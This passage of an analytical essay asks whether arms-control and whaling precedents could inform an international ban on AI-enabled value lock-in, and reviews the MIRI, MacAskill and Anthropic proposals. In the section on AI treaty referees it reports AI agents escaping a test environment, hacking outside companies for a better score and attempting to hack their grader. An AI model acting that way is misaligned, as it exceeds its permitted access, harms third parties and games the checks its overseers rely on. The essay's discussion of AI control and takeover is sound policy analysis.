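The American rejection of the inspection protocol in 2001 is a better match. In USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Donald Mahley objected mainly that visits would expose secrets and fail to catch cheats. These objections are compatible, since each describes one side of the trade-off. Koblentz adds that the safeguards honest countries demand for their secrets make it easier for dishonest ones to hide weapons work.

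Mahley also said that the American government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give useful, accurate or complete information. The ingredients of chemical weapons are poisonous and corrosive, so a limited number of recognisable plants make them, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any biological laboratory of reasonable size could do some weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, possibly tens of thousands. In Coe and Vaynman's model, enough openness will always expose a cheat, and the only obstacle is the danger of being that open. If Mahley was right, the model doesn't fit this case, because two countries with no secrets would still have struggled to verify the ban.

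Inspectors eventually uncovered Iraq's biological programme, so Mahley probably overstated the point. But Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions, and nobody has tried similar inspections across a large modern economy.

The theory gives less support to Mahley's complaint that cheats might escape. In the model, inspection only has to make the risk of being caught outweigh the temptation to cheat. The Arms Control Association made a similar reply to the protocol's critics. Koblentz objects that a small chance of discovery deters only governments that see little use for the weapons. This seems right, and it means the protocol would mainly have deterred countries that the United States was less worried about.

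The trade-off between allowing inspection and exposing military weaknesses doesn't apply to whaling, because an observer on a factory ship learns little that would help anyone win a war. The Soviet Union delayed observers until 1972 because it had illegal catches to hide. Iraq, however, obstructed inspectors when it no longer had the weapons they were looking for. A government may refuse inspection because it is breaking the rules or because it fears looking weak, and outsiders often can't tell which.

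Coe and Vaynman explain which agreements rivals can reach once they want one. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, considers the earlier question of why adversaries would negotiate at all.

### Open departure and secret breach

Norway announced that it would not accept the whaling moratorium and kept hunting. The Soviet Union had accepted the earlier whaling quotas but lied about its catches. The difference matters because other parties learn of a lawful exit while they can still respond.

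The secret breach was much worse by numbers alone. Over roughly thirty years, Soviet fleets hid about four times as many kills as Japan, Norway and Iceland made openly and mostly lawfully in the four decades after the moratorium began. The comparison is rough, since the Soviet fleets hunted when the industry was far larger. But the secret hunts also devastated species that were already rare, while the open hunts mostly took minke whales, which were fairly plentiful.

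False reports also distorted the decisions of countries that were trying to keep the rules. In the 1961–62 Antarctic season, the Soviet Union had volunteered to limit itself to 20 per cent of the total catch. It reported taking 18.5 per cent but took 28 per cent, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham. It also reported 7,971 more Antarctic fin whales than it killed. One historian suspects that the over-reporting was meant to trick the Commission into closing the season early, so that Soviet fleets could carry on without competitors or oversight. Ivashchenko and Clapham doubt that the numbers were large enough for that to work.

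Unlike secret cheating, open departure damages a rule by showing other members how to escape it. Iceland did this when it left the Commission and returned with an exemption. A government that cheats secretly still pretends to accept the rule, which gives the rule some protection. If the Soviet Union had openly left the biological weapons convention in 1976, other governments might have restarted their own programmes.

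Secrecy also kept other countries from getting a warning and preparing. Koblentz considers the reliance on surprise a critical weakness of biological weapons, because a country that knows what its enemy has can stock vaccines and drugs and prepare its hospitals. On balance, the secret breaches did more harm to whales and put more people at risk than the open departures did, although the open departures may have done more to weaken the rules.

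### Factors that came together

The table has seven factors and only four cases, so several explanations would fit it equally well even if the cases people remember were not a biased sample. The recombinant DNA pause was short, involved few laboratories and had famous supporters. Nobody can tell from this one case whether it would have survived without any one of these advantages. In space, the rule was clear, but countries were also unable to hold territory. With biological weapons, most governments thought the weapons were both repugnant and of little use, and each belief made the other easier to hold.

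Changes within a single case are more informative. Norway stopped whaling in 1987, when it feared American sanctions, and resumed in 1993, when it was willing to risk them. The United States never imposed them. Whaling was equally visible in both years, the moratorium was the same, and its opponents still objected to whaling. This is the best evidence in the four cases that outside pressure mattered in its own right, although the scientific case for a total ban on minke whaling had also weakened by 1993.

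The contrast between the United States and the Soviet Union is harder to interpret because the Soviet Union both wanted biological weapons more and could hide them better. In the United States, a Senate committee found the CIA's forbidden toxins and a newspaper exposed the secret biodefence projects, while no Soviet legislator or journalist could have done the same. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the Soviet Union would have cheated if it had wanted the weapons just as much but had been unable to keep them secret.

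## Do these lessons apply to value lock-in?

The lessons apply only in part. An agreement against value lock-in would lack most of the conditions that helped restraint in the four cases. The gain from breaking it could be enormous, preparations would have innocent explanations, and the forbidden act has no clear boundary. Other countries could also still respond when they discovered that the Soviet Union had cheated on the biological weapons ban for nearly two decades, whereas after a successful lock-in there may be nobody able to respond.

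### The prize for moving first

Whaling countries risked sanctions for a modest supply of meat, and in 1967 neither superpower had much to gain from owning the Moon. A lock-in, by contrast, could bring lasting control of the whole world. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that AI may speed up its own development so much that a small lead soon becomes decisive. RAND, an American research organisation, has simulated how early advantages in AI might compound, but cautions that many key factors "remain deeply uncertain".

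Space might increase the potential gains even more. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. Readers of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* disagreed about how much this matters. One expected that whoever first surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would probably dominate everyone else. Another was unsure whether settling the solar system added anything to the ordinary economics of growth, in which an actor with more than half the world's resources might pull steadily further ahead.

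In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that early gains would last. Rockefeller and Carnegie captured huge shares of the oil and steel markets, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its market today. Owners trade, rivals invent substitutes, and governments break up monopolies. This argument is persuasive for companies, but the American government could break up Standard Oil because it was the stronger of the two. No government would be strong enough to do the same to a first mover that commanded the world's strongest armed forces.

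The temptation to break a rule also depends on what an actor gives up by keeping it. Goldstein and Salib point out that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would be more than 350 times larger after two centuries. They infer that a two-century period of reflection meant to prepare for radical change would first have to block even modest growth. A ban on lock-in alone would require much less. But the more it restricted AI and space settlement, the deeper the cooperation it would need, and none of the four regimes required anything comparable from its members.

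### What outsiders could see

Some preparations for value lock-in would be hard to hide. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes a "dominant institution" that for a time has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. To stay dominant, it would have to stop anyone else from acquiring weapons that could threaten it or from leaving to build a rival civilisation in space. Other countries would probably notice the forces and surveillance this required.

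Inspectors would find it very hard to prove what surveillance systems and robot armies were for. Widespread surveillance could help a government entrench itself, but it could also help catch someone preparing to release an engineered disease. Two robot armies might look identical even if one obeyed an elected parliament and the other obeyed a creed that could never be changed. Inspectors face the same difficulty with biological weapons.

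Secrecy might also be easier than it was for the Soviet Union, which had to trust tens of thousands of employees, two of whom exposed its weapons programme. In the scenario that Finnveden and colleagues describe, loyal AI systems could do every job the institution depends on, so many fewer people would know enough to expose it.

AI might make one kind of inspection easier, however. MacAskill suggests that researchers may eventually be able to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, which inspectors could never do with a Soviet general, and that this would let two countries check that each other's military systems obeyed a treaty. Nobody can yet read an AI's goals reliably, and a country would still have to show its rivals every relevant system.

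Distance would make supervision harder. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) doubts that the Outer Space Treaty's rules on supervising companies and visiting other states' stations are practical for missions to other stars. Other governments could see a launch but could not easily check what the spacecraft did when it arrived.

Lock-in may also happen without anyone planning it. Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values might stop changing by default once people no longer die of old age, major inventions run out and anyone can cheaply build an AI that keeps its goals. A rule against deliberate lock-in would not prevent this.

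### Who could do it?

At present, probably nobody could lock in values for the whole world. Goldstein and Salib observe that no institution in history has had the kind of dominance this requires, and that elections, the separation of powers and individual rights all exist partly to prevent it. They ask why people in a society with many competing groups would agree to create such an institution. But a country or alliance could also become dominant without the others' consent by outgrowing them, as MacAskill expects one to do.

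The first actors able to attempt a lock-in would probably be a few governments and AI companies. Having few actors helped the recombinant DNA pause, but more actors gain access as a technology spreads, which had happened with gene editing by the time of He Jiankui's experiment.

Each additional strong actor is another possible defector, but also makes it harder for any other to dominate. Even a stable balance of power could end in a kind of lock-in if star systems were so easy to defend that several powers could each fix their own values in the space they held.

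### Defining the forbidden act

Under a total ban on commercial whaling, an inspector who finds one carcass on a whaling ship usually has evidence of a violation. A ban on value lock-in couldn't be enforced this way, because lock-in is a change in the probability of future values, which a physical inspection can't detect.

The standard definition also covers things that a ban should allow. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish a ruler who rashly makes a personal creed permanent from a society that is unlikely to change its mind because it has already reflected so much. A treaty that copied the definition would therefore forbid the long reflection from succeeding. A permanent ban would itself be a form of lock-in, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some things, such as basic human rights, might be worth making permanent.

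MacAskill's discussion of the American founders shows how strange the results of a ban on value lock-in could be. If the United States wins the race to advanced AI and builds institutions that enforce its liberal principles indefinitely, the founders will have shaped the far future by writing a constitution, though no one in 1787 could have known whether doing so would breach such a ban.

### Lock-in escape velocity

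MacAskill uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which rulers use a short period of secure power to gain a longer one. This could lead to permanent rule even if nobody planned it at the start. For example, suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to keep power for ten years. During that time they make it very likely that they will keep it for another twenty, and then they use the twenty to secure forty.

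The periods double in length, so ten of them would cover 10,230 years. Whether the regime lasts depends on its risk of losing power in each period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is always 10 per cent. The regime then has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods and will certainly fall eventually. If the risk instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. Rulers therefore reach escape velocity only if they use each period to make the next one safer as well as longer.

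Finnveden and colleagues argue that a gradual lock-in would be easier to start than a sudden one because the rulers could spread the cost over time, begin before they have all the technology, and put off deciding which values to preserve. There might never be a clear moment when the lock-in happened.

Other countries would therefore struggle to say when the rule had been broken. In the first year they would see a government able to hold power for ten years, which is common. By the time its intentions were clear, it might be too strong to stop. MacAskill thinks that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, and that reaching escape velocity is probably already possible. It would also be hard to say when a lunar base built one installation at a time had broken a rule, but other countries could still challenge the base after forty years.

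Efforts to prevent lock-in can follow a similar path. MacAskill hopes that a short pause in AI development, or a month-long constitutional convention, might give people time to see that they need a longer one. Jacob Watts, replying to MacAskill's forum post *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, objected that ever longer conventions would also lock the world in for ever longer periods. Watts saw a difference in motive, since rulers who entrench themselves keep the same aims while people who deliberate may change theirs. This is a good distinction, but a suspicious rival would see only that the people in charge had extended their arrangement again.

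### Discovery before completion

Fred Iklé, an American strategist, argued that detecting violations of an arms-control agreement is not enough to deter them. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), he examined the possibility that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) describes how Iklé later distinguished military responses that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement from those that leave the violator worse off. Restoration deters poorly because a violator gains by escaping notice and, if caught, only returns to the starting position.

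A completed lock-in might make both responses impossible. Finnveden and colleagues argue that opponents could not bring down a dominant institution by refusing to work, because its AI systems would do all the essential tasks. They could not easily rebel either, because the institution could afford to watch everyone. In 2022 Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and they expected the price to fall. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) similarly argues that sanctions and lost reputation would not matter to a power that could win outright by defecting.

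The compliance condition therefore depends on timing, since a penalty can deter a lock-in only if others can discover the attempt and respond before it is complete. The four cases give little reason to expect such a fast response. Settling the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths took thirteen years, the full Soviet whale catches stayed hidden for decades, and the NIH punished Martin Cline more than a year after he treated his patients.

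The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already sets deadlines for its inspectors to detect missing nuclear material, based on how long it estimates a state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts for a bomb. A state would need seven to ten days if it started with plutonium metal, one to three months with spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months with low-enriched uranium. The agency cautiously assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants and made all the other parts of the bomb.

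For lock-in, the equivalent would be the time between the first recognisable step and the last moment when others could reverse it. Nobody knows how long that is, and both points would be hard to identify if lock-in were gradual. Inspectors struggle to meet deadlines even when they know them. Patrick Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, writes that the IAEA lacks the resources to meet its timeliness goals at every facility, and finds "scant evidence" that it has prevented a diversion in time.

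Acting early also means acting on weaker evidence, because the accuser has to show what a rival is about to do. Governments have often failed to convince others even of what a rival has already done. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but many allies concluded they could not trust American evidence. Brad Roberts suspects that governments sometimes find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

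He adds that they seldom form a coalition against cheating that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, as did East Asian governments in Iraq's. A lock-in that began as one country's domestic politics might not seem to threaten other countries until it was nearly complete.

### How much damage can one breach do?

Whaling does damage in proportion to the number of whales killed. When Norway kills a few hundred minke whales, the rest of the population keeps breeding, and every other country's restraint still saves whales. By contrast, a single successful global lock-in would make everyone else's restraint useless.

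If a single defector had been able to destroy what each rule protected, the biological weapons ban would have failed within a few years. The whaling moratorium would have failed in its first season, when Japan and the Soviet Union kept hunting under their formal objections. The recombinant DNA pause would have held, but it lasted only seven months. Of the four, only the ban on claiming territory in space has lasted decades without an open breach.

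Suppose again that ten actors could each lock in their values for the whole world, and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, in one year, but only 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, over fifty years. Yet each actor looks fairly trustworthy alone, because it has a 61 per cent chance of refraining for all fifty years.

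The table keeps these invented odds of an attempt and changes what happens next.

| What happens after an actor defects | Situation after fifty years |
|---|---|
| The breach is final and binds everyone | 0.7% chance that values are still open |
| Others stop nine in ten attempts before completion | 61% chance that values are still open |
| Others stop 99 in 100 attempts before completion | 95% chance that values are still open |
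| Others reverse each breach after two years | About five breaches so far, but an 82% chance that none is in force |
| The breach is final but binds only the defector | About six of the ten actors still open to change |

With the same ten actors, a regime can be hopeless or tolerable depending on whether breaches are reversible and whom they bind. If breaches are reversible, the regime can survive several of them, as the biological weapons ban survived the Soviet programme. If each breach binds only the defector, most of the world can go on reflecting on its values. If breaches are final and global, the regime depends almost entirely on stopping attempts in time, and even a system that stops nine in ten attempts has a 39 per cent chance of failure.

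An average risk can also be misleading when one breach is enough for the ban to fail. If nine of ten actors each had a 0.01 per cent chance of breaching it in any year, and the tenth had a 5 per cent chance, the world would have about a 7 per cent chance of getting through fifty years without a breach. Nearly all the danger would come from the tenth actor. But actors influence one another, and shared restraint improves the odds. If all ten always made the same choice, with a 1 per cent chance of a breach each year, the chance of getting through fifty years without one would be 61 per cent.

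Goldstein and Salib question whether a lock-in would be so disastrous. Markets can serve people well even when the participants are selfish, so they think a future with fixed and mediocre values might still go well under good institutions. They concede that this is less comforting if a good life takes more than getting what one wants. Their argument also assumes that markets and democracy survive, and a ruler who could lock in their own values would not have to keep either.

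### Acting from conviction

Most defectors in the four cases wanted something ordinary. Soviet whaling crews wanted bonuses, generals wanted an advantage over the enemy, and the insulin team wanted to beat other laboratories. Cline most resembles someone who would lock in values on principle, because he believed that his treatment might help sick people and that a committee was delaying it.

A person who is certain of the right values may see the long reflection as a needless delay, during which people suffer or worship falsely. MacAskill gives several examples of rulers who acted on such certainty. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I banned the Catholic Mass. Finnveden and colleagues add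 the pharaoh Akhenaten, who tried to stop Egyptians from worshipping any god except the sun disc and gave a monument a name meaning that it would stand forever. Egyptians went back to their old gods after he died, but a ruler with a loyal AGI might be able to prevent such a reversal.

The compliance condition treats conscience as a reason to keep the rule, and conscience probably did help to keep many governments away from biological weapons. But a zealot would feel morally bound to break the rule, so penalties would have to outweigh that conviction as well as the material gain. Public shame would do little to deter someone who expected future generations to be grateful. Others might accept the reflection at first and defect when they saw the debate turning against them.

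Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goals they could never revise. But many rulers have wanted to stay in power for ordinary reasons, and MacAskill expects longer lives to strengthen the temptation, since a ruler who did not age could enjoy power indefinitely.

### What the precedents still offer

The best reason to take the precedents seriously is that nobody can yet lock in values. Countries agreed not to claim the Moon before anyone had landed on it, when they had no lunar property to defend. The whaling moratorium came after whaling countries had built fleets, and the most committed of them objected at once. Fewer established interests would oppose an early norm against lock-in, and officials who later proposed a lock-in would have to argue against a rule their own government had accepted. The norm could also deter more cautious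 people from giving a zealot the help he needed, though it might not stop the zealot himself.

Fear of a rival could also help. A government that expects another to lock in its values has a reason to move first, but it also has a reason to want a rule that binds both. The superpowers accepted the ban on lunar territory partly because neither could be sure of winning the race. But fear supports an agreement only while each side believes the other is keeping it. Many Soviet officials assumed the Americans were still making biological weapons, which gave the Soviets a reason to keep making their own.

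The gains from sharing could also be far larger than in any of the four cases. Forethought's essay on early agreements imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of achieving permanent dominance. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. Suppose each country values resources logarithmically, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The value of the gamble to each side is then

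½ log₁₀(10,000) + ½ log₁₀(1) = 2

which equals the value of a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000, or fifty times as much.

These gains shrink as it becomes clearer which side will win. When the odds are even, 98 per cent of the 10,000 units is left over after each side receives the least it would accept. This surplus falls to 60 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and to 9 per cent when it has a 99 per cent chance. Both sides would accept an even split only while each one's chance is between about 8 and 92 per cent. Forethought concludes that they should agree early, but admits that they might then bind themselves before they are wise enough to choose well. The leading side would also be tempted to break the agreement once it was confident of winning, so the two would have to grow at the same pace and watch each other closely enough that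 no single defection could be decisive.

The calculation is least reassuring about actors with strong convictions. A government that mainly wants comfort and security has little use for the second 5,000 units, but one that wants to spread a single faith or ideology as widely as possible may value every unit equally. In that case the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units to it, slightly more than the even split, and its only reason to share would be the cost and danger of the race.

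## What kind of agreement could forbid value lock-in?

Nobody seems to have drafted a treaty that forbids value lock-in itself. The nearest proposals would restrict advanced AI, the technology most likely to make lock-in possible, or give governments time to agree on something broader. They range from a one-month pause to a halt of several decades backed by military force. The stronger proposals would correct faults that severely weakened earlier agreements, but they would also create powers that somebody could use to lock in values.

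### A month to write the rules

Under MacAskill's plan, governments would agree in advance on signs that AI was about to speed up technological progress enormously, such as benchmark scores, investment figures and economic indicators, and a panel of experts would decide when AI had reached that point. The United States would then stop developing the most advanced AI systems for one month and host a convention to draft treaties on matters existing law barely covers, including new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes the plan but leaves open whether its enforcement and technical details would work.

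The plan forbids very little. A country that wanted to send delegates would have to pause too, verifiably, and refrain from aggression such as stealing American AI models. The main penalty for refusing is exclusion. MacAskill compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the United States largely wrote and whose membership was partly a reward for joining the war against the Axis powers. He expects the United States to have the final say this time as well.

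The plan's strength is its timing. The tripwire should come before any country is far ahead of the rest, while rivals still have leverage, such as the ability to withhold essential equipment. It should also come late enough for politicians to see what is at stake. Because governments would have agreed on the signal beforehand, they would not have to recognise a gradual lock-in while it was happening. But the signal could be wrong. One reader of the plan worried that the experts might declare an explosion that was not happening, or that everyone would wait for one that never came and neglect dangers that built up slowly.

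MacAskill thinks the United States would still be ahead after the pause, because its lead is probably longer than a month. The convention's treaties would be harder to keep than the pause, since they might bind a country that would soon be too strong for anyone to punish. He answers that the United States might keep its word anyway, or might agree to develop AI only through an international project from then on. The first answer relies on the goodwill of the country with the most to gain from cheating. The second is more convincing, but the United States would have to give up sole control of AI just as that control was becoming most valuable.

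MacAskill also suggests that AI researchers could form a union and refuse to continue their work after the tripwire unless the government followed the plan. The 1974 pause in genetic engineering showed how much a small group of experts can do. But the threat of a strike weakens as AI systems take over the research, and many of the strikers might be easy to replace by the time the experts declared an explosion.

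### Treaties with an AI referee

If engineers learn to read an AI's goals, as MacAskill hopes, two countries could go beyond inspecting each other's military systems and jointly train an AI to uphold an agreement between them. Each side would examine the training data and the finished model, and confirm that the copies in use matched that model. Both would give the AI enough control over their weapons or data centres to stop a violation.

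Such a referee could respond to a breach within hours, without needing the Security Council's permission. It might also ease the trade-off between inspection and military secrecy, because it could search a base and report only whether the base complied with the treaty.

Nobody could trust an AI treaty referee built with present methods. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents also tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them. A treaty referee that behaved the same way might learn to satisfy its inspectors without enforcing the treaty.

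Even a reliable referee could itself lock in values, since MacAskill's main example of value lock-in is an AI that upholds a fixed text forever and can overpower anyone who objects. The treaty could require the referee to shut down on a certain date, or whenever the parties jointly asked it to, but that clause would need more careful checking than any other. The technology would also become available only at about the same time as the danger, because engineers who could build a referee that always enforced its treaty could also build a police force that always obeyed a dictator.

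### Halting superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers believe that superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe, which might take decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

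The central rule would make it illegal for anyone to train an AI with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could watch the run and halt it. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the agreement would allow.

The agreement would control computation by controlling chips, which is possible because so few companies can make them. MIRI's *Summary* explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Members would have to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored building. An international technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards.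 Members could request inspections at short notice and would have five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected breach. Employees could report violations confidentially and would have legal protection if they did.

Much of this seems to correct weaknesses in the Biological Weapons Convention. The deadline for answers and the protection for employees address the stalling and secrecy that hid the Soviet programme for so long. A large data centre is also harder to hide than a germ laboratory, because it is expensive, uses a lot of electricity and needs parts from a handful of suppliers.

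But the agreement also restricts research into better training methods, because these would let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips. A few researchers with ordinary computers could do some of that work in secret. The technical body would have to rely on interviews and informants, so this part of the agreement could easily be as hard to verify as the biological weapons ban.

The penalties begin with trade restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could attack a facility with software or weapons, even in a country that never joined. The agreement makes leaving much harder than the whaling convention does. A member must give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure it cannot go on to build superintelligence. Either superpower seems unlikely to hand over its chips when leaving.

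The voting rules are a weak point. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, approves short-notice inspections and makes its decisions unanimously. If that rule covers inspections of the Council's own members, either country could block an inspection of itself, just as the Security Council's permanent members can. The agreement partly compensates by letting each country gather its own intelligence and act on credible evidence. Enforcement between the two superpowers would then depend on each one's fear of what the other might do.

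The agreement restricts a technology and does not directly ban value lock-in. A government could obey every article while using permitted AI to watch its citizens and entrench its rule. The halt would help greatly by denying rulers the most powerful tool for lock-in, but only until developers learned to make superintelligence that reliably does what its makers want. A ruler would need such a system to lock in their values, so a ban on lock-in would matter most when this agreement was due to end.

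Scher and colleagues believed in late 2025 that their plan was technically sufficient to stop superintelligence, but warned that progress in AI could undermine it. They conceded that governments lacked the will to adopt it and that it would create some risk of authoritarian rule, though less than the present course would.

### What AI companies have promised

Some AI companies have already promised to stop, and competition has weakened those promises. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required the company to have safety measures in place before its models reached certain levels of ability. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if those measures fell behind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the commitment covered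 both developing and deploying models.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI's 2023 framework had ruled out further development of a model that remained critically dangerous after safeguards, but in April 2025 the company reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

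Anthropic rewrote its commitments in public, which is closer to legally leaving a treaty than to secretly cheating on it, though many outsiders think it broke them (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). But even a country leaving the whaling convention has to give six months' notice, whereas a company can revise its own policy whenever it likes. Anthropic made the promise in 2023, when doing so was easy because the dangerous models were still hypothetical, and gave it up when keeping it might have become expensive.

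Companies sometimes stop when they are frightened. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the hacking incident had forced the company to pause training. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, cites a count showing that almost 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed.

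The letter asks for much less than the biologists' appeal did in 1974. Paul Berg and the other signatories put off their own experiments, while the AI researchers kept working and asked for the means to slow down later. The researchers explained that competition put pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording far too mild, since many experts believe AI could destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz defends the vague wording because it let people sign even if they disagreed about how great the danger was or whether to slow down yet.

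In September Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whether or not its rivals did. This could improve on self-reporting, but only if the evaluators are independent. Soviet whaling fleets made illegal catches with the knowledge of the inspectors on board.

On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would also require risk assessments, tests and audits, let the government block risky training, and limit how fast AI could be used to build better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic will meanwhile wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. In *AI*, Parekh (2026)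 reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days almost absurdly short (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from superintelligence. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, and six 90-day waits about a year and a half. Even the longer delay is far shorter than the centuries Ord has in mind for a long reflection, though it would be long enough to hold MacAskill's convention.

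Others object to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

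| | MacAskill's convention | MIRI's agreement | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's 2023 promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Experts declare that AI has passed a threshold | Countries join | A company trains a more capable frontier model | Safety measures fall behind a model's abilities |
| Forbidden act | Frontier AI development for a month | Superintelligence, large training runs and some research | Using the new model too soon to build the next | Training more powerful models |
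| Checks | Countries that attend must pause verifiably | Chip tracking, inspectors, informants and spies | Audits and resident evaluators | Mainly the company's own tests |
| Penalties | Exclusion from the talks | Sanctions, then force | Government can block training | Damage to reputation |
| End | One month, unless extended | When superintelligence is safe | When lawmakers change it | When the company rewrote it |
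| Past weakness repaired | Waiting until countries have interests to defend | No inspections, slow detection, easy exits | Reliance on self-reporting | None |
| Past weakness repeated | Trust in the strongest party | Vetoes by the strongest parties | No hold over other countries | Exit at will |

### When the enforcer is the danger

Only MIRI's agreement would plausibly stop a determined defector, but it is also the most open to Robin Hanson's objection. Hanson argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that irreversible change usually comes from many small choices that reinforce one another, so he thinks only something like a world government could prevent it.

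In the passages that *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reproduces, Hanson predicts that people living under such a body would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the regime took a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. The whaling moratorium is a modest precedent, since members adopted it as a temporary measure and a quarter of the votes can now preserve it. MIRI's agreement goes further, because fundamental amendments need the consent of every member of the Executive Council. Either superpower could therefore veto an end to the halt, although the other could still withdraw.

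A more competent enforcer doesn't solve this. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson takes some comfort that present forms of government seem unable to manage a whole world for long, but he worries that a better form might succeed. His example is futarchy, in which people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy whose goal was to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at preventing rivals from arising. An AI referee would raise the same worry.

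Some readers of Hanson's argument replied that a long reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse, as long as it forbade those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Another answered that changes differ only in how hard they are to reverse, so hardly anything except extinction is strictly irreversible. The first reply does help the case for a ban on lock-in, since such a ban could leave most economic and cultural change alone. But any such ban would need an enforcer strong enough to defeat the most powerful government in the world, and nobody could then overpower that enforcer.

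### Limiting the enforcer

The obvious remedy is to give the enforcer narrow powers. Forethought's series suggests that an international project should limit only the most dangerous AI abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and promote useful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. An agency that could count chips but had no say over speech, religion or trade would find it harder to impose an ideology.

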